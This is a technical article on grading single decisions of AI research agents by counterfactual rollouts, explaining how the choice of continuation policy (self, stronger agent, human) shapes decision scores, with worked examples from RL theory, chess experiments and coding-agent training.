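# Who should carry on? Choosing the continuation policy when a research decision is scored by counterfactual rollout

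## What does it mean to score a research decision by playing it out?

A counterfactual rollout is a way to grade one decision in a longer piece of work. An evaluator returns to the moment of the decision, tries each available choice, runs the work to its end each time, and compares the final results. Backgammon programs have used the method since the 1990s, and in 2026 several groups applied it to agents built on language models. In a research project, the end may come hours or days after the decision, and somebody has to make all the choices in between, so the score depends partly on how good those choices are.

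### Agents, trajectories and decision points

An AI research agent is a language model inside a program (the harness) that controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and when the work continues. With these tools the agent reads papers and code, edits files, starts training runs and inspects the results, usually within fixed limits on time and computing power.

By mid-2026 such agents could do the engineering of a machine-learning project without help, but their judgment about what to try was weaker. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model access for each. The agents completed all the engineering but gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Newer models do better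 on narrower problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models plan experiments for a separate coding agent on eight tasks with a clear numerical goal. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute on average (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Both studies grade whole runs, but a good or bad run can contain both good and bad decisions.

A trajectory records a run as an alternating sequence of states and actions. For coding agents, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the state as the project's files, the task description, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. In a research project, the state also includes trained models, experiment logs and the remaining budget. An action is a single step, such as opening a file or launching a job.

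Most actions in a project have little effect on its outcome. A decision point, or fork, is a moment when at least two directions are open and the choice between them does affect the outcome. A direction is larger than a single action and may take hundreds of steps to follow. A branch is everything that happens after the project takes one direction at a decision point.

PFDelta, a physics benchmark, provides a real example. A neural network estimates how power flows through an electricity grid and is graded on power-balance loss, which measures how badly its answers violate the physical laws of the circuit. An agent that wants to improve the published network can tune the existing recipe by searching for better settings, such as the learning rate, or build a new training objective that includes the power-balance loss. Tuning takes little work and rarely breaks anything. A new objective needs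 new code and can make training unstable, but it directly targets the loss used for grading.

### Why the result of one run does not grade the decision

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on PFDelta four times under identical conditions, with eight GPUs and twelve hours per run. The runs cut the loss by 64.4, 65.3, 32.5 and 29.4 percent. The paper attributes this wide spread to the fact that only two of the runs found the new objective. In another run, the agent could search only over settings, and the gain was 4.6 percent.

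The estimated value of the new objective depends on which runs it is compared with. The two high runs average about 65 percent and the two low ones about 31, so the new objective would be worth some 34 points. Compared with the run that only tuned, it would be worth 60. The low runs evidently made other useful changes to the network or its training, so "no new objective" and "tuning only" are different alternatives. Both figures may also reflect earlier differences between the runs, which did not split at a common point. An agent that arrived at the new objective may already have understood the problem better, or written better code, than one that did not.

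Luck can also have a large effect on the result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each, asking the agent to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They measured quality by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. For a typical pairing, the standard deviation across runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. Retraining an agent's finished program from scratch reproduced its score to within about 0.0002, so the variation came almost entirely from differences in what the agents had done.

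The same thing happens across whole benchmarks of software tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that an agent's success rate varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and that some variation remains even at the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's output. Those rates are averaged over many tasks, which reduces the variation, and a single decision in one project has no such averaging.

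The result also depends on execution and later choices. If the agent writes the new objective with a sign error, the run fails and the idea looks bad. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Good Move?* that in video games, a mistake can follow a useful move, and good play can rescue a poor one. A research project leaves more room for both because so much work comes after the choice.

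### The procedure

Counterfactual rollouts deal with these difficulties by keeping the starting point and the later decision-maker the same and repeating the work. The steps for the PFDelta decision would be as follows.

1. The evaluator restores the project to its state just before the choice, including files, logs, conversation and remaining budget.
2. The evaluator forces one direction, say the new training objective, whatever the agent itself would have preferred.
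3. Someone carries the project on from there until the budget runs out or the work is complete.
4. The benchmark's own test grades the final network.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 1 to 4 several times for this direction, and equally often for the other one.
6. The evaluator averages the grades for each direction and subtracts one average from the other.

In symbols, s is the state at the decision point and d is a direction. A policy is a rule, possibly with some randomness in it, that selects the next action from what has happened so far; a language model with its harness and settings is one. The continuation policy, written μ, is whoever or whatever makes all the choices after the forced option. With Y for the final result, where higher is better, the branch value is

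Q^μ(s, d) = E[Y | s, do(d), μ].

E is the expected value, the average over infinitely many repetitions. The term do(d) means that the evaluator imposed the direction. Imposing it removes a selection effect, because runs in which an agent picked the new objective by itself are probably better prepared for it than the rest.

In practice the evaluator has K runs with results Y₁ to Y_K, and estimates the branch value by their mean, (Y₁ + … + Y_K) / K. The decision score is the value of the chosen branch minus the value of an alternative d′, both under the same continuation policy:

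D^μ(s; d, d′) = Q^μ(s, d) − Q^μ(s, d′).

A positive score means the chosen direction leads to better results than the alternative when μ completes both branches. If a strong agent completed one branch and a weak agent the other, the score would reflect the difference in their skill as well as the merit of the decision.

These definitions come from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from rewards. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis, 2008) gives the standard form, in which each run starts in a state, takes the action in question, and follows a given policy up to some horizon. The total reward is then averaged over K such runs. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025), a 1990s backgammon paper reposted in 2025, estimated the worth of every legal move by letting the original player continue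 the game from it. Choosing the move with the best estimate cut that player's error rate, in some cases by a factor of five or more.

In the closest match for language models, *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) study agents that answer questions by searching documents. They restore the agent's tools to a saved point, run the action it chose and an alternative, and let the same frozen model complete both runs. Their score differs slightly because it subtracts the average value over a range of possible alternatives instead of the value of a single named one. They also stress that the score depends on both the available alternatives and the continuation policy.

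Other versions use fewer runs. Li and colleagues keep the coding agent's original run as one branch and add a single new run for the other. This estimate is right on average but very noisy in any one case. Yang and colleagues play out every available action in their games four times, for at most ten moves each time.

None of these experiments concerns a research project. The same definitions apply to one, but scoring a decision takes much more compute. On PFDelta, four runs for each of two directions, each using eight GPUs for the full twelve hours, would take 768 GPU-hours. Four runs may also be too few. If results within each branch have standard deviation σ, the decision score has a standard error of σ√(2/K) with K runs per branch. Experiments are usually planned to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent level. That takes about 16 runs per branch if the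 difference is σ, and about 63 if it is σ/2. Because each research run takes so much compute, only large differences between directions are likely to be detected.

### The continuation policy nobody chose

Step 3 of the procedure requires only that someone carry on, so an evaluator can easily overlook the choice of who does. But there is always a continuation policy, μ. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels the better of two directions by how recorded attempts turned out, so its continuation policy is the agents in those recordings. When a laboratory looks back on its own projects and asks which decisions turned out well, the answer depends on the staff who did the work at the time. A different team might have made the abandoned direction succeed.

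Stopping a rollout early is also a continuation policy. A ten-move limit gives a move no credit for a benefit that appears at the fifteenth. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed small experiments based on recent papers on language processing, and a separate agent attempted each one with a single GPU and at most 45 minutes. Each branch ends after that one experiment. This is suitable for judging whether a small test was worth running, but a direction that needs a second or third experiment before it yields anything would score poorly.

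Two agents can also share the role. In TasteVal, the model under test makes the later research decisions and a fixed coding agent implements every experiment, so the results depend on both the model's research judgment and the coding agent's programming skill.

### Expert preference and later publications

Many evaluations of research judgment don't play anything out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, grades by preference. A language model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. The best model,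 Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent of them.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so a high score on TASTE shows that a model shares experts' preferences, but not that the preferred projects would have gone better. Expert preferences do not always predict results. Kanke cites experiments in which expert reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ideas, but the models' advantage disappeared after researchers carried out both sets. An expert who compares two proposals presumably also imagines somebody doing the work, but the label does not record whom.

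One clear advantage of preference is that it works where no final number exists. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting deception in a model, which requires judging what the model believes and intends. Without some way to grade Y, rollouts produce no scores to average.

Another approach compares a proposal with what researchers later published. Jaffe and Sherburn mention evaluations that match a model's ideas to later high-impact papers, and Kanke describes one that checks a model's suggested next step against the step the project's researchers took. Such records are plentiful and cost little to use, but they cover only the directions that somebody pursued. A good idea that nobody took up counts as a miss, and because the rejected direction has no result, the difference in value between it and the chosen direction can't be calculated.

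An evaluator who plays the decision out has four main candidates for the continuation policy μ. In self-continuation, the agent whose decision is being scored carries on in every branch. In reference continuation, one designated agent, often a stronger one, carries on no matter which agent made the decision. Best-of-n continuation makes n independent attempts from each branch and counts only the best result. Finally, people can take over and carry out each direction themselves.

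## Why does the score depend on who carries on?

Two evaluators can follow the same procedure at the same decision point, run enough rollouts to average out the noise, and still disagree about which direction was better. This can happen when they use different continuation policies, because some directions take much more skill to finish than others.

### A short direction and a long one

Direction A needs one more step and gives a result of 1 if that step succeeds. Direction B needs ten more steps and gives a result of 3 if all ten succeed. A failed step ends the branch with a result of 0. In the PFDelta project, tuning the existing recipe is roughly like A, and building a new training objective is roughly like B.

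Let r be the probability that the continuing agent completes any given step, and suppose the steps succeed or fail independently. The branch value of A is r. All ten steps in B must succeed, which happens with probability r^10, so its branch value is 3r^10.

| Success rate per step, r | Value of A | Value of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.48 |
| about 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0 |
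| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.05 | +0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.80 | +0.85 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | +2.00 |

The order changes where r = 3r^10, which simplifies to r^9 = 1/3, so r is about 0.885. An agent that chose B gets a decision score of −0.48 if someone with r = 0.80 completes both branches, and +0.85 if someone with r = 0.95 does. Both scores are correct, because each is the average amount that a team whose agent has that r would lose or gain by taking B.

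B is far more sensitive to skill because its value scales with r^10. Raising r from 0.80 to 0.95 increases A's value by 19 percent and B's more than fivefold.

Real projects usually allow more recovery from failure than this. Suppose the agent with r = 0.80 notices when a step fails and has time for one more independent try. Its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, which makes B worth 1.99 and A worth 0.96. A larger budget, or a harness that reports errors clearly, could therefore reverse the order of A and B without changing the underlying model.

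The same multiplication applies when chess players take advice from an engine, a program that evaluates a position by assuming both sides go on to play the best moves. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated the chance that a person would find that whole sequence by multiplying the chances of finding each move. In this model, a player's chance of preferring the best move to the second-best depends on how much better it is and how small a difference the player can detect. If the best move is always better by half a pawn, the model puts the chance of finding eight best moves in a row (counting both sides' moves) at about 95 percent for an expert, 8 percent for an intermediate player and 2 percent for a beginner.

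Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine evaluations often have little practical value for non-experts. The skill levels are assumed, however, and no beginners played the positions. The calculation also treats every missed best move alike, although the value of a branch depends on how much each mistake lowers the result as well as on how many mistakes there are. In the A/B example one failure loses everything, but missing the best move makes almost no difference when the second-best is nearly as good.

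### How the losses add up

Ideal continuation means that every later choice is the best one available. Write Q*(s, d) for the value of a branch under ideal continuation. The execution shortfall of the branch is the gap between this and its value under the actual continuation policy:

L^μ(s, d) = Q*(s, d) − Q^μ(s, d).

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, breaks this gap into the losses from single choices. The loss from a choice is the value of the best option at that moment minus the value of the option taken, assuming ideal continuation after either one. If V*(s_t) is the value of state s_t under ideal continuation, the loss from action a_t is

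ℓ(s_t, a_t) = V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t).

It is zero for a best choice and positive for any other. By the lemma, the execution shortfall of a branch equals the expected sum of the losses from all later choices:

L^μ(s, d) = E[ℓ(s₁, a₁) + ℓ(s₂, a₂) + … + ℓ(s_T, a_T)],

where μ makes the T choices that follow the forced direction.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma for endless tasks in which later rewards count for less, so their version has a scaling factor that depends on the discount. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives the plain sum used here, for a task with a fixed number of steps.

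Just after the forced direction, the project is worth Q*(s, d) if everyone acts ideally from then on. Each later choice lowers this ideal value by the amount of its loss. Luck can also raise or lower the value, but these changes average to zero. When the project ends, no choices remain, so the ideal value equals the actual result. The expected drop from Q*(s, d) to that result is therefore the expected sum of the losses.

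The average covers the states that the actual agent reaches. An agent that corrupts its training data early on makes its later choices in a damaged project, and its losses there count even though an ideal agent would never have been in that position. No damage is counted twice, though. If an ideal agent could repair the data in an hour, the original mistake loses only that hour. When the actual agent fails to notice the problem and trains on the bad data for a week, the rest of the damage counts against those later choices.

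If the ideal agent in the A/B example never fails a step, every failure is an avoidable mistake. With r = 0.80, the first step of B has a 20 percent chance of losing 3, an expected loss of 0.60. The agent reaches the second step 80 percent of the time, so the expected loss there is 0.48. The expected loss keeps falling, to 0.38 at the third step and 0.08 at the tenth. The ten losses add up to a shortfall of 2.68, which matches the direct calculation, 3 − 0.32. A has one step and a shortfall of 0.20.

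A long branch has more steps that can fail, but its shortfall can still be small if each failure loses little. If each failed step in B lost only 0.01 and the work could continue, the ten steps would lose 10 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02 in total, a tenth of A's shortfall.

### From shortfalls to the decision score

The value of any branch under μ is its ideal value minus its shortfall. Subtracting one branch from the other gives

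D^μ(s; d, d′) = D*(s; d, d′) − [L^μ(s, d) − L^μ(s, d′)],

where D* is the decision score under ideal continuation. The score under μ is the ideal score minus the difference in shortfalls.

With r = 0.80, the ideal gap is 3 − 1 = 2 in favour of B. The shortfalls are 2.68 for B and 0.20 for A, a difference of 2.48, so B's score against A is 2 − 2.48 = −0.48, as in the table. With r = 0.95, the shortfalls are 1.20 for B and 0.05 for A, a difference of 1.15, so B's score is 2 − 1.15 = 0.85.

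An agent distorts the comparison when it copes much worse with one direction than with the other. A generally weak agent does not necessarily do so, because any loss that is the same in both branches cancels. Rollouts under one continuation policy cannot separate the quality of an idea from the agent's ability to carry it out. A score of −0.48 might mean that B is a slightly worse idea, or that B is a much better idea that this agent usually fails to carry out.

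Nobody has an ideal agent to compare against, but Kakade and Langford's lemma holds for any two policies. An evaluator can therefore use a strong agent instead and measure how much the score changes. Some of the losses may then be negative, because the weaker agent will occasionally make a better choice than the strong one would.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) uses a thought experiment to show how confusing the two policies can make its own method fail. In that method, a learner drives for a while, tries an action and hands control to an expert, who finishes the trip. The learner then trains to prefer actions after which the expert did well on the rest of the trip. In the thought experiment, there are two roads, a short one along a narrow ridge between cliffs and a long, safe one. The expert drives the ridge without trouble,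 so expert continuation favours the short road. The learner therefore picks it and, if no policy available to the learner can stay on the ridge, eventually falls off. As with A and B, the score correctly identifies the better road for the expert, but the learner needed to know which road was better for itself.

A score can also go out of date as the agent improves. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis study an algorithm that labels an action as good if it has the highest value under the current policy. The algorithm trains a new policy on these labels, then repeats the rollouts with that policy because the best action may have changed.

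### When the order cannot flip

Suppose direction d is better than d′ under ideal continuation. By the formula, the order flips only if d's shortfall exceeds that of d′ by more than the ideal gap. If the shortfalls are equal, neither the order nor the size of the score changes. This might happen if the two directions differ only in which dataset to use, and the later work is identical and equally affected by mistakes.

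The order also holds if one branch is better under every continuation policy under consideration. Suppose a direction C needs one step, like A, but yields 3. Its expected value is 3r, compared with r for A, so C is better at every success rate above zero, even though the shortfalls are unequal and the size of the score changes with r. Whether one branch is always better can depend on the range of policies considered. B beats A for every agent with r between 0.90 and 1, so a laboratory that uses only such agents can treat B as the better direction, but it cannot assume the same for a partner with a weaker agent.

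Shortfalls are never negative, which gives a more practical test. If d is already worth more under the actual agent than d′ could be worth under any agent, then no improvement in skill can put d′ ahead. At r = 0.95, for example, B is worth 1.80 and A can never yield more than 1. The test requires an upper limit on what the rejected direction could achieve. Some research metrics have one, such as accuracy, which cannot exceed 100 percent, but it is often too high for the test to be conclusive.

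Games provide some evidence on how often the ranking of actions stays the same under an extreme change of policy. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) calculated the value of each action in every reachable state of 155 small game environments, including shortened Atari games, assuming that all later actions were random. In 104 of the environments, about two-thirds, always taking the action with the highest such value gave perfect play. In the other 51, this rule could lead to a worse result.

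These environments are deterministic, with only 3 to 18 possible actions and at most 200 steps. In a research project, random commands would almost never produce a working experiment in any branch, so the two-thirds figure does not carry over to research. It does show that a large difference in skill need not change which option is best.

### Chess moves for a weaker partner

Chess is convenient for testing rank reversal with players of realistic skill, because engines can stand in for an ideal player and other programs imitate people at a chosen level. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) introduces two team games in which a strong engine shares control of its pieces with a weak one.

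In the tag-team game, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak engine plays it, and the two cannot consult. In hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak engine chooses a move with a piece of that type. The weak engine in the main experiments was Maia 1100, a network that predicts the moves of people rated 1100 on the site Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile. The standard strong engine was Leela, an open-source program that is modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero and plays far above human level.

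The researchers then built three alternatives to Leela that take the partner into account. The first, Tree, searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. The second, Expector, looks two turns ahead in the tag-team game, averages over who might play them, and picks the move with the best expected outcome. The third, Attuned, is a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 games played by mixed teams. Each alternative teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia, and also played Leela one-on-one. The table gives the share of points won, counting a draw as half a win, so 50 percent means equal strength.

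| Strong engine | Tag team, with Maia | Hand and brain, with Maia | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia, as a control | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three alternatives lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess but beat it when both sides had a weak partner. In the control, a team with a second Maia in the strong engine's role lost badly, which rules out the explanation that any engine closer to Maia's level makes a better partner.

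Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning, as judged by a separate copy of Leela. This measure is close to the loss in the performance difference lemma, with Leela in place of the ideal player. In the tag-team games with Expector, its moves lost 1.37 percentage points on average, 0.21 more than the opposing Leela's 1.16. Expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's partner.

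Part of this advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which increased that player's losses. The researchers separated this effect from the benefit of helping a partner by building one version of Expector that only set traps and another that only helped its partner. The trapping version scored 62.5 percent and the helping version 57.0 percent. The second figure is more relevant to research, where a good direction may leave a weaker colleague with manageable work but there is usually no opponent to trap.

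The partner's style mattered as well as its strength. The researchers weakened another engine, Stockfish, to about the level of Maia 1100 and used it as the partner. The Expector designed for Maia then scored 44.0 percent, below Leela, while one designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55.0 percent. Two agents with the same average skill can make different mistakes, so a direction that suits one may not suit the other. A single success rate like r doesn't capture this difference. A mismatch mattered less when the partners were more alike. With 23 networks that each imitated a particular person, an Expector built for the nearest general skill level had a median score of 53.3 percent and clearly beat Leela's team in 18 cases.

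### One forced move, then a human

In the tag-team game, the strong engine keeps returning at random, so the weak partner is only part of the continuation policy. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) used a design much closer to a counterfactual rollout. They forced one move, then let a player of a given level continue alone. They compared Stockfish's preferred move, chosen on the assumption of near-perfect play afterwards, with the move that has the highest estimated value if a person of that level plays on.

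The first test used simulations in which a network trained on 256 million positions from human games continued the game 64 times from each of 500,000 positions, at five skill levels. The move chosen for a human continuation did better than Stockfish's move at every level, by more than 2 percentage points in win rate for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. This pattern is expected from the shortfall formula, because better players have smaller shortfalls, so their scores can differ less from the ideal ones.

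The same network chose the human-oriented moves and played out the games, which may have favoured those moves. In a test that avoids this problem, twenty chess players completed 600 games from positions where the simulations had predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. They took over just after the forced move and played against the simulated human. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the human-oriented move than after Stockfish's, by over 35 points in the weakest group. In the strongest group there was no difference, although the simulations had predicted one.

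Narayanan and colleagues selected positions where the two moves should differ, so the 35 points show how large a reversal can be but not how common reversals are. The averages over randomly chosen positions, between 0.3 and about 2 points, are a better guide to the typical effect of a single chess move. A research direction commits the project to far more work than one move does, so the shortfalls can be more unequal, but chess experiments cannot measure how much more.

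The researchers also varied how often the assistant could step in. When it rarely did, the human made nearly all the later moves, and the human-oriented advice worked better. When it often did, the assistant made many of the later moves itself, and Stockfish's advice worked better at every skill level. For players rated 800, the human-oriented advice remained better with up to half of their moves replaced, but for players rated 2400, only with up to about 5 percent replaced.

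## What does the score mean when the agent itself carries on?

In self-continuation, the agent that made the decision also completes every branch. If π is that agent's policy, then μ = π and the decision score becomes

D^π(s; d, d′) = Q^π(s, d) − Q^π(s, d′).

When the agent itself carries on, the score is how much its expected final result changes if it takes d instead of d′ at this decision point and otherwise behaves as usual. The score holds only for this agent with its current tools and budget, so for the same model and the same choice, it could be positive with two hours left and negative with twelve, or the reverse.

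The agent can also use the score to improve. Suppose it switches direction wherever an alternative has a higher Q^π than its usual choice. By the performance difference lemma, its expected result changes by the expected sum of these differences in Q^π over the states that the new agent reaches. None of the differences is negative, so the expected result cannot get worse, even though every score was calculated with the old agent carrying on.

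### Why let the agent finish its own work?

The main reason to let the agent itself carry on is that the score then forecasts unattended use. A laboratory that leaves an agent alone with PFDelta over a weekend gets whatever that agent can make of the direction it picked. If the agent makes a sign error in the new training objective and never notices, the laboratory is stuck with the result, even if a better programmer would have caught the error. The forecast fails if staff check the work every morning and fix mistakes, because they are then part of the continuation policy. Scores computed without them will be too low for directions that need help.

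Scores under self-continuation also reflect the value of precautions. Suppose an agent can spend an hour of its budget on automatic checks that catch failed steps. An ideal agent never fails a step, so under ideal continuation the hour is wasted. But for the weaker agent in the A/B example, catching failures and retrying was enough to make the long direction the better one.

The method needs no second agent. This matters most for the strongest models, because there may be no better agent to finish their branches. There is also no handover, because the agent that resumes the project wrote its code and notes.

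Finally, no direction gets credit for a success the agent could not reach. This matters when the scores are used as training data. An agent that learns to prefer a direction because an expert can finish it may end up like the learner on Ross and Bagnell's ridge.

Under self-continuation, two agents can make the same choice in the same state and get different scores because one programs better, so the scores cannot rank agents by judgment alone.

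### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

Counterfactual Rollout Replay, Li and colleagues' method for training coding agents, uses self-continuation. The agent receives a software project with a reported issue and has up to 50 turns to submit a fix. The fix earns 1 if it passes hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Under the standard training method, GRPO, the agent attempts each task eight times, and every action in an attempt gets the same credit, equal to the attempt's result minus the average of the eight. A sensible action in a failed attempt therefore counts as a bad one. Replay gives separate credit to up to four actions per attempt.

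1. A selection rule ranks the steps by how uncertain the agent was about its action, with extra weight for actions that change the project, such as file edits. It skips steps where the agent was almost certain.
2. The system restores the project to its state before a selected step and samples a different action from the agent's own policy.
3. The same agent carries on from there until it submits a fix or runs out of turns.
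4. The credit for the original action is the original attempt's result minus the new one's.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to fix a numerical-precision bug. On its third turn it opened the test file, found the relevant tolerance and went on to submit a correct fix. In the replay it opened the documentation instead, never found the tolerance and failed. The credit for opening the test file is therefore 1 − 0 = 1.

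Li and colleagues warn that one such pair does not show what the action contributed. Suppose the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time after the original action and 40 percent of the time after the alternative. The true difference in success rate is 0.1, but a single pair can only give −1, 0 or 1. It has the right sign 30 percent of the time, the wrong sign 20 percent of the time, and is a tie the other 50 percent.

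### What Proposition 1 guarantees

The paper's Proposition 1 concerns the average of many such differences. For a step t fixed in advance, with state s_t and original action a_t,

E[R − R̃] = Q^π(s_t, a_t) − E[Q^π(s_t, ã)].

Here R is the result of the original attempt, R̃ is the result of the replay, and ã is an alternative drawn from the agent's policy with the original action excluded. The proof is that both attempts start from the same state and continue under π, so the expected result of each is a branch value by definition.

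The right-hand side is closely related to the advantage, the usual reinforcement learning measure that compares an action with the average over everything the agent might do, including that action. If the alternatives keep their original relative probabilities, the replay average is the advantage divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the original action. The two have the same sign, but the replay average is five times as large for an action that the agent takes 80 percent of the time.

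The guarantee covers a step fixed in advance, but the actual rule selects a step based on the whole attempt, which can skew the comparison. For example, if attempts that go wrong contain many uncertain late steps, the rule will select those over early ones. The early steps it does select will then come mostly from attempts that went well. Li and colleagues therefore do not claim that the full training procedure is unbiased.

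The proposition also assumes that the restored project behaves exactly like the original. To approximate this, the researchers ran each task's known solution three times and dropped tasks whose test results varied, which removed 6.8 percent of the candidates from one source and 9.4 percent from the other. In a research rollout, random variation in neural network training would mostly add noise, but a missing file or a changed software package could favour the same branch in every run, and averaging more runs would not correct that.

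Even a perfect estimate would describe only this agent and the alternatives it is likely to think of. An agent that always tunes settings on PFDelta will rarely sample a new training objective, so replay will rarely measure what one would have been worth.

### Does the extra computation pay off?

Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B with replay and, separately, with GRPO, for about 40 hours each on eight GPUs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model solved 41.7 percent after replay training and 36.7 percent after GRPO. GRPO completed 37,824 ordinary attempts in that time, compared with 24,000 for replay. A GRPO run of 24,000 attempts had already reached 36.4 percent, so the additional attempts added only 0.3 percentage points.

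Part of the gain might come just from finding better attempts to learn from. The researchers checked this in a smaller comparison with equal computing time, where one version trained on the replayed attempt whenever it beat the original. That version solved 34.4 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for GRPO and 36.2 percent for replay, so most of the benefit seems to come from scoring the decisions.

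These results show that scores from self-continuation can help the agent that produced them. No version of the experiment let a stronger agent finish the branches, so the results do not establish that self-continuation is the best continuation policy for training.

The method's resource demands limit how far it carries over to research. In a test with one training run per setting, the advantage over GRPO disappeared when restoring and replaying took four times the resources, and a research branch can occupy several GPUs for hours. Training can tolerate noisy individual scores because it combines up to 96,000 of them, but an evaluator grading one research decision needs repeated runs of that decision.

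### An expert proposes and the agent completes

The alternatives can come from a different model than the agent that carries on, as they do in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The method trains CK-Pro-8B, a small model that answers questions by searching the web and reading files, starting from its failed attempts. At each step of a failed attempt, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions and rates them and the original action from 0 to 1.

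If the original action rates below 0.45 and an alternative above 0.65, the small model resumes from that alternative and finishes without further help. The researchers keep the alternative only if the small model reaches the correct answer. They then train the model to prefer the alternative to the original action.

The completion check reduced the 4,126 training pairs produced by Claude's ratings alone to 671, about 16 percent. Yet the smaller set worked better. On 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the model scored 35.9 percent before training, 43.6 percent after training on the unchecked pairs and 49.5 percent after training on the checked ones.

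Most of the actions that Claude rated highly did not lead the small model to a correct answer. Some may have been poor suggestions, and others good ones that the model could not follow up on. Claude never completed the branches itself, so the experiment doesn't show which were which.

The score also varied with the source of the proposals. The trained model scored 49.5 percent with successful alternatives from Claude and 42.7 percent with successful alternatives of its own. That is a difference of seven answers out of 103, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that an agent can carry out some good moves that it would not have thought of.

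A check of this kind is weaker than a decision score. The procedure selects the original action because it failed once, never replays it, and keeps the alternative because it succeeded. Even if both actions lead to success 30 percent of the time, the procedure will sometimes record that the alternative turned a failure into a success. This shows that the agent can succeed after the alternative, but to show that the alternative is better, the researchers would also have to replay the original action.

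For research decisions, experts or a stronger model could likewise list the directions worth testing, while the agent under test carries out each one. The scores would still measure what this agent can achieve, but they would also cover directions it might never have proposed.

### What the agent would do and what it could do

One objection to self-continuation is that a good direction remains good even if this agent would pursue it badly. This raises the question of whether to judge a choice by what the agent would do next or by what could be done next. Moral philosophers have debated a very similar question since the 1970s. Actualists hold that what a person ought to do depends on what they would do afterwards, while possibilists hold that it depends on what they could do.

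The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) introduced in 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees and then doesn't write it, the student will get no job. The professor is able to write the review, but if she agrees, she will put it off and never write it.

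Suppose the three outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0. An actualist says she should decline, because declining would lead to 1 and agreeing would lead to 0. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) is the best-known defence of this view. It judges an option by what would really follow if the person took it, including anything they would go on to do. A possibilist says she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her, which is worth 3.

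Scoring by self-continuation is actualist. Scoring by ideal continuation resembles possibilism but sets a stricter standard. Possibilists consider what the professor herself can do, and in the example she can write the review. A research agent often fails because it lacks the skill, and possibilists do not require anyone to do what they cannot.

The possibilist standard for an agent would therefore be the best continuation within its own abilities. Those abilities are hard to define for a language model, because it has some tiny probability of producing almost any text, including a perfect solution. The encyclopedia describes two accounts of ability. On the looser one, people can complete a series of actions if they can do each action when its turn comes. On the stricter one, they can complete the series only if they would do so, given that they wanted to at the start.

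### Objections to each side

The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to the worst outcome. If the professor agrees because she could write the review, but then doesn't, the student is left with no job. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write it. An evaluator can accept this reply and still use self-continuation, because the forecast is also conditional, being about which direction is best given that this agent will carry on.

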